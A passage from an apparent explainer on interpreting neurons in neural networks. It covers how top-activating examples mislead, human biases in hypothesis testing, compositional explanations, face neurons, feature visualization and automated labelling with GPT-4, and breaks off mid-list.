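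### Below the top of the range

Even within one corpus, the inputs that activate a neuron most can differ from those that activate it moderately. Suppose that a neuron in an image network responds to lighthouses and zebras, with these counts in a large dataset:

| Activation | Lighthouses | Zebras |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 40 | 0 |
| 7 to 9 | 160 | 100 |
| 5 to 7 | 100 | 900 |
| 3 to 5 | 0 | 3,000 |

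Zebras make up 93% of the pictures in the table and account for about 89% of the neuron's influence on later layers, if a picture's influence is proportional to its activation. But the fifteen top-activating pictures are all lighthouses, so a researcher who looks only at those will confidently report a lighthouse neuron.

Looking only at top-activating examples can also hide a genuine connection. If a neuron's top examples are all lighthouses, someone might think it responds to the coast. Seeing that zebras also activate it, but less strongly, would suggest that it responds to stripes, which is easy to test with a plain white lighthouse.

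Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each neuron in the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. On average, the top 0.2% of images, about a hundred, accounted for only 1.5% of a neuron's total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. Each top image has several times the effect of an average one, but there are very few of them. The total includes every change, helpful or harmful, so tiny changes on thousands of irrelevant images may make the top images look less important than they are.

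One of these neurons, number 136, fires for snow and skiing at high activations and for dog-like animals at lower ones. Oikarinen and Weng describe these as two distinct roles. Dog sledding would connect them, and huskies do appear in snowy photographs, so the association could have come from the training data. Comparing huskies on snow with huskies on grass would help show whether the neuron responds to the dogs themselves. Other neurons are more consistent. Number 140, for example, fires for birds across its range, though for different kinds at different levels.

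*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations of image units into five ranges and labels each range separately. Mu and Andreas had earlier judged 31% of units polysemantic from their highest activations alone. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five ranges and judged about 85% polysemantic. One unit's labels included windmills, closets and amusement parks.

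Part of that increase comes from having more chances to find a mismatch. If each of five ranges independently had a 31% chance of looking mixed, 84% of units would look mixed in at least one range. The lowest activations also tend to get labels such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also produces for untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues call their judgements subjective. The 85% figure is probably better read as a sign that inspecting only the top activations misses a lot than as an estimate of how many units are polysemantic.

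Language models show the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia with many apostrophes among its strongest activations but few in the middle and lower parts of its range. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied how a neuron in Llama-3.2-3B that they associated mainly with science and technology responded to news articles. Within the neuron's range for that category, the examples at the lower end included an article about genetically altered marathon racers, and the articles near the middle were about computer chips. The articles at the upper end were less purely about technology than those in the middle because they mixed it with business, as in one on subscription plans for Wi-Fi.

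People who learn what a unit responds to from its most extreme examples are worse at predicting its response to less extreme ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, showed people the images that activated a unit most and least, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. People were right about 80% of the time when the new images were also extreme. Their accuracy dropped sharply when the images came from the 99th percentile of activation, and kept falling at the 95th and 85th. Some later studies of sparse autoencoders therefore had raters judge examples from the whole range of activations without knowing their source.

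Sampling from the whole activation range can produce a better or worse label than using only the top examples. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes one feature where a label written from the whole range identified activating texts with 93% accuracy, compared with 74% for a label written from the top examples. For another feature, the label from the top examples had 89% accuracy, while random examples led to a rambling description of food, leftovers and the pleasure of eating that scored 54%. When features share neurons, weak activations may be interference from other features, and a label written to cover them can miss a pattern that was clear in the top examples.

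## What experiments on people show about explaining and confirming

Whichever examples researchers start from, they have to think of a label and decide how to check it. Since at least 1960, psychologists have studied how people do both. Their participants worked with number puzzles, invented vehicles and fictional firefighters instead of neurons, so the results can show which mistakes labellers are likely to make, but not how many labels are wrong.

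### The 2, 4, 6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. They tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set followed it. They were supposed to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

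Six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Twenty-two announced a wrong rule, most often "increasing in intervals of two", and one never announced a rule. The students who were wrong had tried an average of 3.7 sets before announcing their rule, compared with 8 for those who were right. Fifteen of the 22 had tried no sets that conflicted with the reasons they had given.

One student tried 1 3 5, then 16 18 20, then 99 101 103. All three followed the rule, and she concluded that the numbers "can hardly have any other connection" than adding two. When Wason told her this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number was the average of the other two. She then proposed that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. These last two proposals are the same rule in different words, and she gave up after 45 minutes. Wason suggests that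 changing the description made students like her think they had changed the rule. The same could easily happen with a neuron's label. Replacing "sleekness" with "streamlined shape" feels like progress, but the two labels lead to nearly the same predictions.

Wason acknowledges that some students may have expected an ordinary number-series puzzle with only one possible answer. Of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten gave the correct rule at their next attempt and three made no further announcement. But an experimenter had told these students that their rule was wrong, and a researcher labelling a neuron has no one to do this.

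### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

People often call Wason's result confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha (1987) argue in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that much of what people call confirmation bias is better described as positive testing, the habit of checking cases that one expects to have the property in question. Whether this habit can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the truth.

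If the rule is "rising numbers", a student who guesses "rising by two" will hear "yes" to 20 22 24 and to every other set that fits the guess. Only a set that breaks the guess but follows the rule, such as 2 4 7, can show that the guess is too narrow. If the rule were instead "consecutive even numbers", the same guess would be too broad, and 2 4 7 would get the "no" that the student expected. The student could then discover the mistake only through a positive test, which uses a set that fits the guess, such as 1 3 5.

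Labels for neurons can go wrong in both ways. Suppose that a neuron fires for cat faces, cat legs and car fronts, and for nothing else, and that all the cats and cars in the dataset happen to be sleek. The label "cat faces" is then too narrow and "sleek things" is too broad. A researcher could check either label in four ways:

| What the researcher checks | "Cat faces" | "Sleek things" |
|---|---|---|
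| Whether new pictures that fit the label fire the neuron | They all do, so the error stays hidden | Snakes don't, which exposes the error |
| Whether new pictures that don't fit the label fire the neuron | Car fronts do, which exposes the error | None do, so the error stays hidden |
| Whether pictures that fire the neuron fit the label | Car fronts don't, which exposes the error | They all do, so the error stays hidden |
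| Whether pictures that don't fire the neuron fit the label | None do, so the error stays hidden | Snakes do, which exposes the error |

Reading top-activating examples tests whether pictures that fire the neuron fit the label. It can show that a label is too narrow, provided the researcher reads new examples and not only the ones that suggested the label. But unifying explanations tend to be broad, because they have to cover every facet, and firing examples can't refute a label whose only fault is being too broad. Finding that another hundred cats and cars are all sleek would not help. It would help to test whether other sleek things, such as snakes and ferrets, also fire the neuron. That is a positive test, so the habit that misled Wason's students is useful for testing the sleekness label.

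Real datasets contain boxy cars and fluffy cats. If neuron 4e:55 also fires for those, "sleekness" is too narrow an explanation as well as too broad, and any of the four checks could reveal the error.

### When positive tests are efficient

Klayman and Ha also worked out which tests are more likely to find a mistake. Let t be the share of all inputs that fire a neuron and h the share that fit its label. Let f₊ be the probability that an input that fits the label fails to fire the neuron, and f₋ the probability that an input that doesn't fit the label fires it anyway. Every input that fires the neuron either fits the label or doesn't, so t = h(1 − f₊) + (1 − h)f₋. Rearranging gives

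f₊ = 1 − t/h + f₋(1 − h)/h

If the label covers about as many inputs as the neuron fires for, then h = t and f₊ = f₋(1 − t)/t. For a neuron that fires for 1% of pictures, f₊ is 99 times f₋. If only half of the pictures that fit its label make it fire, a picture that fits the label has a one in two chance of exposing the error, while a picture that doesn't fit has a chance of about one in 200.

Klayman and Ha argue that this is the usual situation, because people mostly investigate rare things. Schizophrenia, one of their examples, affects less than 1% of people. Even Wason's very broad rule covers only a sixth of all possible sets of three numbers. Positive testing failed in his experiment because the students' guesses covered far fewer sets than the rule did.

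The formula also suggests that false unifying explanations should be easy to refute. If 10% of pictures show something sleek and the neuron fires for only a tenth of those, it will not fire for a randomly chosen sleek picture nine times out of ten. The test depends on choosing pictures unlike the known facets. Someone who tests sleekness with panthers and sports cars is acting much like the student who tried 99 101 103.

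It can also help to give the rival hypothesis a name. Klayman and Ha describe a version of Wason's task in which Tweney and colleagues labeled increasing sets "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of answering yes or no. Participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of each. They solved the task much more often. A researcher could likewise name the sleekness and list accounts of 4e:55 and look for examples of each.

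### What asking for an explanation does

Wason didn't ask his students to explain why 2, 4, 6 followed the rule. People who label neurons usually try to explain why certain inputs belong together, and there is evidence that explaining affects what people notice. In *The Hazards of Explanation* (2013), Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder asked 240 people to learn which of ten invented vehicles were called "Dax" and which "Kez". Each description included a unique colour, three irrelevant details and one detail related to climate. One Dax was made in Norway, another drove on glaciers, and another was heavily insulated. Participants could memorize the ten colours or work out that a Dax was a vehicle for cold places. The climate details have no word in common, so finding the pattern is much like finding one concept behind a neuron's facets.

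For half of the participants, the pattern always held. For the rest, two of the ten vehicles broke it, a different two on each pass through the set, so only the colours were reliable. After classifying each vehicle, participants learned its correct category. Some then had to explain why the vehicle might belong to that category, while others said aloud whatever they were thinking. Participants continued until they had classified all ten correctly or gone through the set 15 times.

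When there were exceptions, 52% of those who explained never classified all ten correctly, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. When the pattern always held, the explainers learned slightly faster, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. In both cases the explainers knew more about the climate details afterwards and less about the colours.

In a second experiment, 164 people learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Age and personality predicted the answer either perfectly or with exceptions. One group explained each individual's behaviour while studying, and the other expected to explain it later. Explaining again led to more errors only when there were exceptions, mainly on the exceptions themselves. The difference appeared by the second of five passes and remained in the fifth, although participants saw the correct answer every time.

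Someone who explains a neuron gets no correct answers to learn from, which probably makes exceptions easier to overlook. A labeller who asks why a neuron fires for both cats and cars may settle on sleekness and pay little attention to a fluffy cat among the examples. A labeller who only lists what is in each picture has less reason to ignore the fluffy cat. This is an extrapolation from experiments about vehicles and charity donors, in which nobody had to interpret a neural network.

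Williams and colleagues also point out that ignoring exceptions is sometimes right. If observations are noisy, a learner who takes every exception seriously can miss a real pattern. Neurons are noisy in this sense when features share them, because the features interfere with each other.

Looking for unity can also help people find the right answer. *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization* (Williams and Lombrozo) found in earlier experiments on category learning that explaining made people more likely to discover a pattern that covered a broad range of cases, even when a less complete pattern was easier to see. If a neuron has a unifying concept, a prompt to explain could therefore prevent the opposite mistake of calling its facets unrelated. The prompt helps or harms depending on whether there is a concept to find, which the labeller doesn't know beforehand.

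### Explanations that outlast their evidence

Writing an explanation can affect how someone responds to later evidence. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, gave Stanford undergraduates descriptions of two firefighters, one successful and one not, along with each man's answers to questions about taking risks. The successful firefighter preferred risky choices in the version given to half of the students and cautious ones in the version given to the rest.

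In the second of two experiments, some students then learned that the cases were fictitious and the researchers had assigned them at random. Half of these students had first written an explanation of the relationship they had seen. All the students estimated how often successful and unsuccessful firefighters in general would choose the risky option, both overall and on five new questions.

The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between students who had read that risk-takers succeed and students who had read the opposite. If learning that the cases were fictitious had removed their influence, the gap would be about zero.

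| What the students did | Gap in overall estimates | Gap on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned that the cases were fictitious | 111 | 81 |
| Wrote an explanation, then learned | 74 | 68 |
| Learned without writing an explanation | 54 | 36 |

The two firefighters still influenced the students after the researchers told them that both were invented, and the influence was greater among students who had written an explanation. Each group had only ten students. Explaining had a significant effect when Anderson and colleagues combined their three measures, but not on the overall estimates alone. Among students who had read that risk-takers succeed, explaining made almost no difference to the overall estimates.

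The kind of explanation may also matter. In the first experiment, some students gave a general reason, such as that firefighters must take risks to save people, while others only restated what the two cases showed. Those who gave a general reason held on to their belief more strongly. The second experiment found a weak relationship in the same direction, but it was not significant.

Anderson and colleagues ruled out the simplest alternative by interviewing the students, who had understood and believed that the cases were fictitious but still thought the relationship was true. One student, who had read that risk-takers succeed, warned the researchers that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative". Ten students in another condition had come to believe that it was negative, or something close to that.

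Keeping a belief after losing the original evidence can be reasonable. As Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, thinking about a relationship can remind people of other evidence for it. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, so they can't both have moved towards the truth.

Something similar could happen with BERT's neuron 221, which looked like a detector of song titles until Bolukbasi and colleagues tried other text. A researcher who had already written about why a language model would need to recognize song titles would still have that reason after seeing the Wikipedia sentences. It might be a good reason for some part of BERT to recognize song titles, but it would no longer be evidence about neuron 221. Researchers are also seldom told outright that their data were made up. Results from a second dataset can usually be disputed, so an explanation may be even harder to give up.

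### Naming what a calculation finds

People have to name the results of factor analysis, as they do neurons. This method takes many measurements of the same objects and looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that account for the correlations between the measurements. The analyst then names each factor by looking at which measurements go with it.

Armstrong (1967), in *Derivation of theory by means of factor analysis*, invented an analyst called Tom Swift who has to classify 63 metal boxes. Swift's staff take eleven measurements of each box, six of which, such as volume and weight, follow from the other five (length, width, thickness, density and cost per pound). Swift finds three factors that account for about 90% of the variation and names them compactness, intensity and shortness. After his staff add more measurements, including hardness and melting point, he gets five factors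 and names them impressiveness, cohesiveness, intensity, transference and length.

The boxes' real dimensions were known from the start, so "compactness" is clearly a poor description of how they vary. But Armstrong made up the names as part of a satire, so the example shows that people can name a misleading factor, not how often they do. Armstrong also cites a real case, Cattell's 1949 analysis of 69 national cultures, which included "bourgeois philistinism" among its twelve factors.

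Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, objected that Swift had simply used bad methods. They repeated his analysis on similar data and got nearly the same three factors. Then they allowed factors to correlate, since thick boxes also tend to be wide, and decided how many to keep partly by comparing the results with those from random numbers. This gave four factors, which matched thickness, width, length, and a combination of density and cost. The combination makes some sense for this set of metals, because gold is both the densest and the most expensive. But it would predict the price of lead badly, because lead is dense and cheap.

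Swift had also ignored any measurement whose loading (the strength of its link to a factor) was below 0.7. Preacher and MacCallum found that this hid substantial links. In their version of the three-factor analysis, for example, a box's total edge length had a loading of 0.65 on one factor and 0.76 on another. A reader who sees only the links above the cutoff gets a simpler picture of the factor than the data support, much like someone who sees only a neuron's top-activating examples.

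Armstrong thinks analysts need a theory before they look at the data, or they will have no way to judge the result. His critics, Preacher and MacCallum, think a better analysis can recover meaningful factors without one. Both could be right about neurons. If a neuron mixes several features, any single name for it will probably be poor, and separating the features could help more than looking for a better name. But the researcher still needs a way to tell whether the separation worked, and being able to name the results isn't enough.

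### Which word does not belong?

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) introduced a way to measure whether a set of items makes sense to people without asking them to name the set. The paper studied topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into groups called topics. Researchers had usually judged a topic by whether they saw a theme in its most probable words.

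Chang and colleagues took a topic's five most probable words, added one that was improbable in that topic but common in another, and asked people to find the intruder. In "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people quickly pick "apple". If the five words have no clear theme, people have to guess and are right about one time in six. Eight people judged each topic from three kinds of topic model, trained on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia.

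Many topics did well on the intruder test, including one with "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Another had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight people chose "taxis" as the intruder, although it came from the topic. Someone asked to name that topic would probably have said "politics" and ignored the word "taxis". The intruder test makes such a word harder to overlook.

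The test would be easy to adapt to neurons. A researcher could mix one picture that doesn't fire a neuron with five that do, and ask people who don't know the proposed label to find the odd one out. For 4e:55, a sleek intruder would be particularly useful. If people can't pick out a dolphin among the cats and cars, then whatever they think the pictures have in common also applies to dolphins, and the researcher can check whether the neuron fires for dolphins too.

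A low score on such a test doesn't prove that the items are unrelated, though. Chang and colleagues found that models that were better at predicting the words in new documents often had topics that made less sense to people. The correlated topic model generally predicted best but did worst with human judges, possibly because its topics are related to one another, so an intruder from a neighbouring topic can look as if it belongs. A grouping can therefore be useful to a model even if people can't see what its items have in common.

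### People who use interpretability tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, studied a task closer to explaining a model than number puzzles or word lists are. They observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to see whether two tools for explaining models helped them notice common problems in building and evaluating models. One tool, SHAP, divides responsibility for a model's prediction among its inputs. The other builds models that add up a separate effect for each input, so that people can inspect the effects one at a time. According to Jude's (2020) class summary of the study, the main result was that the data scientists tended to trust the tools too much.

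The data scientists had relevant training, but they made a different mistake. They believed a tool's explanation too readily, whereas someone who looks at cats and cars and thinks of sleekness came up with the explanation alone. The result is more relevant to people who later read the label, particularly if it comes with a chart or a score.

Peters and colleagues argue that scientists tend to overgeneralize by default when they draw conclusions from observations. They base this on combined findings from several areas of cognitive science, so it is a reason to expect the tendency among interpretability researchers but not a measurement of it.

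An experiment could measure how often interpretability researchers find a unifying concept that isn't there and how often they miss one that is. To measure the first error, some sets of pictures would combine the top-activating examples of two unrelated neurons, presented as if they came from one. To measure the second, other sets would come from a single neuron with varied facets and a unifying concept that earlier tests had confirmed. Half of the researchers would explain why the neuron fires, and half would list what they see.

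## Neurons with varied facets that turned out to have, or lack, a common thread

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, tried to count how many neurons in one network had a common thread. They studied a random sample of 128 of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognize scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. A computer search produced a description of each neuron, and the two researchers then decided whether the items in it belonged together. They judged that 69% of the sampled neurons detected a meaningful combination of things and 31% were polysemantic.

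### Searching for a formula

The search used photographs in which people had labelled the pixels with 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, Mu and Andreas marked the 0.5% of positions where its activation was highest, then looked for the concept whose pixels best matched those positions. They scored each match by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one of them. IoU ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

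They also let the search join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. It scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, combines those with further concepts, keeps the ten best results, and repeats until the formulas contain up to ten concepts. For neuron 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula added sports pitches and several kinds of court, excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. Most of its concepts are plainly sports grounds, which was not clear from the label "bullring" alone.

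Across all neurons, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some rise was expected, because formulas of up to ten concepts include the one-concept formulas. Both scores are also low. If a neuron's region and its formula's region are the same size, an IoU of 0.099 means only 18% of each region overlaps the other.

Beam search can miss the best formula. If a neuron fires only for white ceilings, "white" and "ceiling" each cover far too many pixels, so the search may drop them before combining them. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, solved this by calculating the highest score that any extension of a partial formula could reach. Their algorithm can skip all the extensions if that score is lower than one already found. They found that when labelled concepts overlapped, 10% to 40% of the formulas from beam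 search were not the best available. Anyone looking for a common thread in such a formula may be trying to connect items that a better search would have left out. Even the best formula can contain only concepts that someone has labelled.

### Cradles, buses and fire escapes

Mu and Andreas sorted the 128 neurons into four groups:

| Their judgement | Neurons | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
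| The concepts are related | 50 | Vineyards, orchards and cornfields |
| The concepts look unrelated but share a visual pattern | 28 | Cradles, buses and fire escapes |
| The neuron detects a narrower version of a concept | 10 | Water that isn't blue |
| At least some concepts are unrelated | 40 | Bookcases and fire stations |

They read "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails. The dataset had no label for rails, so the search could not generate or score that explanation. It came from two people looking at the pictures, as did the readings of other neurons in this group. If all 28 readings were wrong, the share of meaningful neurons would fall from 69% to 47%.

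The count could also be wrong in the other direction. The formula for the neuron in the table's last row includes garage doors, video shops, bookcases and fire stations. The neuron may respond to large fronts divided into rows of rectangles, which would cover most of that list. This is a guess, but it is no stranger than Mu and Andreas's reading of another neuron as "dome-like things", when that neuron's formula lists cockpits, waves and viaducts. Whether a neuron counted as meaningful or polysemantic depended partly on what the researchers happened to notice.

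A label for the common property wouldn't always settle the question. Mu and Andreas described neuron 32 as a detector of red things, and "red" was one of the labelled colours. That label scored 0.045, while a short list of places, including fire stations and bullrings, scored 0.058. The lower score doesn't refute the colour explanation, because only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations count towards the score. A neuron could respond to redness and still leave most red pixels unmarked.

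A researcher could test the vertical rails explanation with images of prison bars or a radiator, which have vertical bars but aren't on the list, and of a cradle with solid sides, which is on the list but has no bars. The researcher could also turn a drawing of vertical bars on its side, which should reduce the neuron's activation if it detects vertical rails.

Mu and Andreas edited images, but not in a way that could separate these explanations. They pasted a cradle into a photograph of a street, and the network changed its answer to "fire escape", a scene that the neuron helps it recognize. A cradle is on the list, so the list and the rails explanation predict this result equally well. The edit also didn't work reliably when they varied the cradle's size and position. Another of their edits was more informative because it changed a single property named in the neuron's explanation, as a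 test of the rails explanation should. One neuron fires for water that isn't blue and contributes to the answer "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, several networks answered "grotto" instead.

### Words that lead to the same answer

Facets can also belong together because of what they predict. Mu and Andreas applied their method to a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One neuron fired when the second sentence contained "sitting", "sleeping" or "eating". In the training data, these words often appear in sentences that contradict the first one, and the neuron pushes the network towards answering "contradiction". The concept of rest and comfort could also unify the three words, but that explanation would omit their link to contradiction.

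In one example, the first sentence described a woman holding two golf balls while reaching into a golf hole, and the second said that she was sitting down. The network correctly answered "contradiction". Mu and Andreas then removed the part about reaching, so that the sentences no longer conflicted, and the network gave the same answer. This suggests that the network was relying on a shortcut, though it doesn't show how much this neuron contributed. The shortcut also can't fully explain the neuron's facets, because "nobody" is another strong sign of contradiction in the data, but a different neuron mainly responded to it.

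### Hummingbirds, microphones and watermarks

Researchers have tested some neurons much more thoroughly. They mostly chose neurons they found interesting, so the results can't be used to estimate a success rate for neurons in general.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1. The pictures that most strongly activated one of them showed the mesh of a microphone, the feathers on a hummingbird's head, the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick, the brushed metal of an MP3 player and the text of a watermark. The researchers proposed that the neuron fires where an area of fine detail (high spatial frequency) borders a smoother one (low spatial frequency). They had not expected to find neurons like this.

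The neuron also fired at changes of texture within a single object, such as where the MP3 player's metal meets its shiny screen, so detecting the edges of objects doesn't fully explain its behavior. Many of the pictures do fit that explanation, since they show a sharp object against a blurred background.

The researchers then drew artificial patterns with fine waves on one side and coarse waves on the other, varying the angle and the difference in frequency. Each neuron fired for a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle. The patterns contained no feathers, mesh or metal, so we would not expect this result from a list of those things.

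The weights fit the explanation too. All the detectors take their strongest inputs from the same two groups of earlier neurons, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. Each group excites a detector on one side of the detector's receptive field and inhibits it on the other. The researchers found similar neurons in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, though similar training photographs could explain the match. The explanation is slightly incomplete, since the fine-texture group also responds a little to bright green and magenta.

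Someone who had never thought about spatial frequency could easily have called this neuron polysemantic, because its facets have almost nothing in common as objects. Mainly people who work with images have a name for the property that connects them.

Mouse neurons appear to respond to a similar contrast. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons while mice looked at 5,100 photographs, and trained a network to predict the responses. For each neuron, they used the network to generate 20 pictures that should excite the neuron strongly but were as different from one another as possible. When they showed these pictures to the same mice, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as to their single best picture.

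For many neurons, the pictures had two parts. One part could contain any patch of a particular texture, while the other needed a fixed pattern. In about 77% of neurons, the part that could vary had the finer detail. Ding and colleagues used their model to simulate responses to images in which stripes replaced both the objects and the backgrounds. The model predicted that 39% of neurons would respond most to a boundary where only the stripes' frequency changed, 22% to one where only their angle changed, and 38% to one where both changed. The label "high-low frequency detector" would therefore be too narrow for many of these neurons.

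### Face neurons, clocks and fruit

Neuroscientists have long studied "face neurons" in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, an area of the brain involved in recognizing objects. These neurons fire more for faces than for other things, but they also respond somewhat to clocks, round fruit and single eyes. The weaker responses aren't strong evidence against the label, because a clock looks a little like a face. It would be a bigger problem for the label if the neurons fired as much for something that didn't look like a face as they do for faces.

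Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, searched for images that strongly excite face neurons. An algorithm started from noise, showed images to a monkey, kept the ones that produced the most firing, varied them, and repeated. The resulting images excited face neurons about as strongly as photographs of faces did. One neuron fired 26 times a second above its background rate for human faces and 64 for its evolved images.

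Bardon and colleagues then asked people whether each image contained a face, and had others rate how face-like it was from 1 to 5:

| Image | Answered that it contained a face | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the image generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
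| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn photographs show that the generator's unrealistic style can't explain most of the difference. A remaining problem is that the neurons belonged to monkeys and the judges were human. When people had to describe the images evolved for face neurons in one word, they most often answered "monkey". Still, people rated photographs of monkey faces at 3 or higher, well above the evolved images.

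Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces, not to faces as a category. With natural images, though, the face explanation did fairly well. The neurons tended to fire more for images that people rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44. More face-selective neurons also tended to follow the ratings more closely when only objects without faces were compared.

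This makes it unlikely that faces, clocks and fruit are an arbitrary list. In *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues recorded responses to hundreds of objects and found that a neuron's responses to things other than faces predicted how strongly it favoured faces. This is further evidence, since we would have no reason to expect it if the facets were unrelated. Colour and simple shape didn't explain the relationship, so the common thread isn't roundness either. The neurons seem to respond to a property, or a closely related group of properties, that has no everyday name.

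Calling these facets unrelated would be a mistake, even though no ordinary noun describes what these neurons detect. A property without a name can still support predictions. If a neuron's responses to tools and furniture predict its responses to fruit and clocks, there is a common thread to investigate.

Other experiments give conflicting evidence on whether face neurons respond to visual features or to the category of faces. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared 100 pictures of objects in which people see a face with 100 pictures of similar objects in which they don't. It attributes the neurons' responses more to the parts of the objects than to their face-like arrangement, which favours visual features. But *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports that face neurons also fired for the part of a scene where a body indicated that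 a face should be, even when no face was visible. The features of a face can't explain that response, but a concept of faces could, as could a learned association, since faces and bodies usually appear together.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, found that what a face neuron encodes may depend on when it is measured. They showed monkeys more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, face neurons responded to faces and objects according to the same general visual features. If the picture was a face, the neurons then switched within 20 milliseconds to a different code, which carried more information about whose face it was. They did not switch for other objects.

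The change didn't depend on how strongly a neuron responded. Animal bodies without faces excited the neurons more than some faces did but didn't trigger the change, while some degraded faces triggered it despite producing weak responses. So Bardon and colleagues could be right that strong firing doesn't require a face, even if the later response depends on something much closer to the face category. Recording the neurons' responses to the evolved images and checking for the change would test this directly.

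The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* reports that Grace Lindsay, a researcher at New York University, thinks neuroscientists should give up the idea that a neuron has one fixed response to particular stimuli. Variable responses are less of a problem for InceptionV1, whose neurons always give the same activations for the same picture.

### What optimized pictures can settle

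The evolved images and the feature visualizations of 4e:55 both come from searching for images that make a unit fire most. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether such images show how a network processes ordinary photographs. They first built units whose images were deliberately misleading.

Suppose that D is the activation of a unit that detects doughnuts, and F is the activation of one that detects feathers. A small added classifier, E, outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that feature visualization produces. With a very large constant k, the new unit's activation is

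A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the doughnut term is zero and A equals F. For an artificial image, E is 0, so the feather term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues modified every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

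Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a circuit like that, so they also examined unaltered networks. They reasoned that a good visualization of a cat unit should activate much the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. But the visualizations activated largely different units. They also proved that feature visualization is guaranteed to be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general.

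Geirhos and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. A picture made only of whiskers and eyes lacks the legs, sofa and carpet in a photograph of a cat, so the two should activate some different units even if the picture correctly shows what one neuron detects. But their results do show that a feature visualization needs support from other evidence.

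The high-low frequency detectors have that support, since the photographs, artificial patterns and weights would point to the same explanation even without optimized pictures. The case against sleekness in 4e:55 is weaker because it rests mainly on optimized pictures, which the network may not process as it does photographs. Those pictures are probably not misleading in the way the doughnut is, since cats and cars also appear in the photographs that activate the neuron.

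The same doubt applies to the images evolved for face neurons. A supporter of the face explanation could say that monkeys never see such images, and that "face" is a reasonable description of what the neurons respond to in normal life. That defence works if the explanation was only about natural images, but if it was that the neurons represent the category of faces, the evolved images are fair counterexamples. Someone who proposes an explanation should specify which inputs it covers before testing it. Otherwise, they can dismiss any failure as an unnatural case.

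Researchers can also check whether the natural images that excite a neuron resemble the optimized ones. Ding and colleagues used their model to search 41 million patches of photographs for ones that should excite a mouse neuron as strongly as the optimized images. Only 0.006% of the patches met this standard, and they closely resembled the optimized images but were less varied.

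## Explanations written by language models, and an audit of them

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes per neuron and forty hours a week, a person would need almost 25 years to label them all. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) instead used GPT-4 to label the neurons and to check the labels.

### Explain, simulate, score

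The researchers first run 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 XL and keep the 20 that activate a neuron most. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, the method then has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads top-activating text, along with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and writes one short explanation of what makes the neuron fire.
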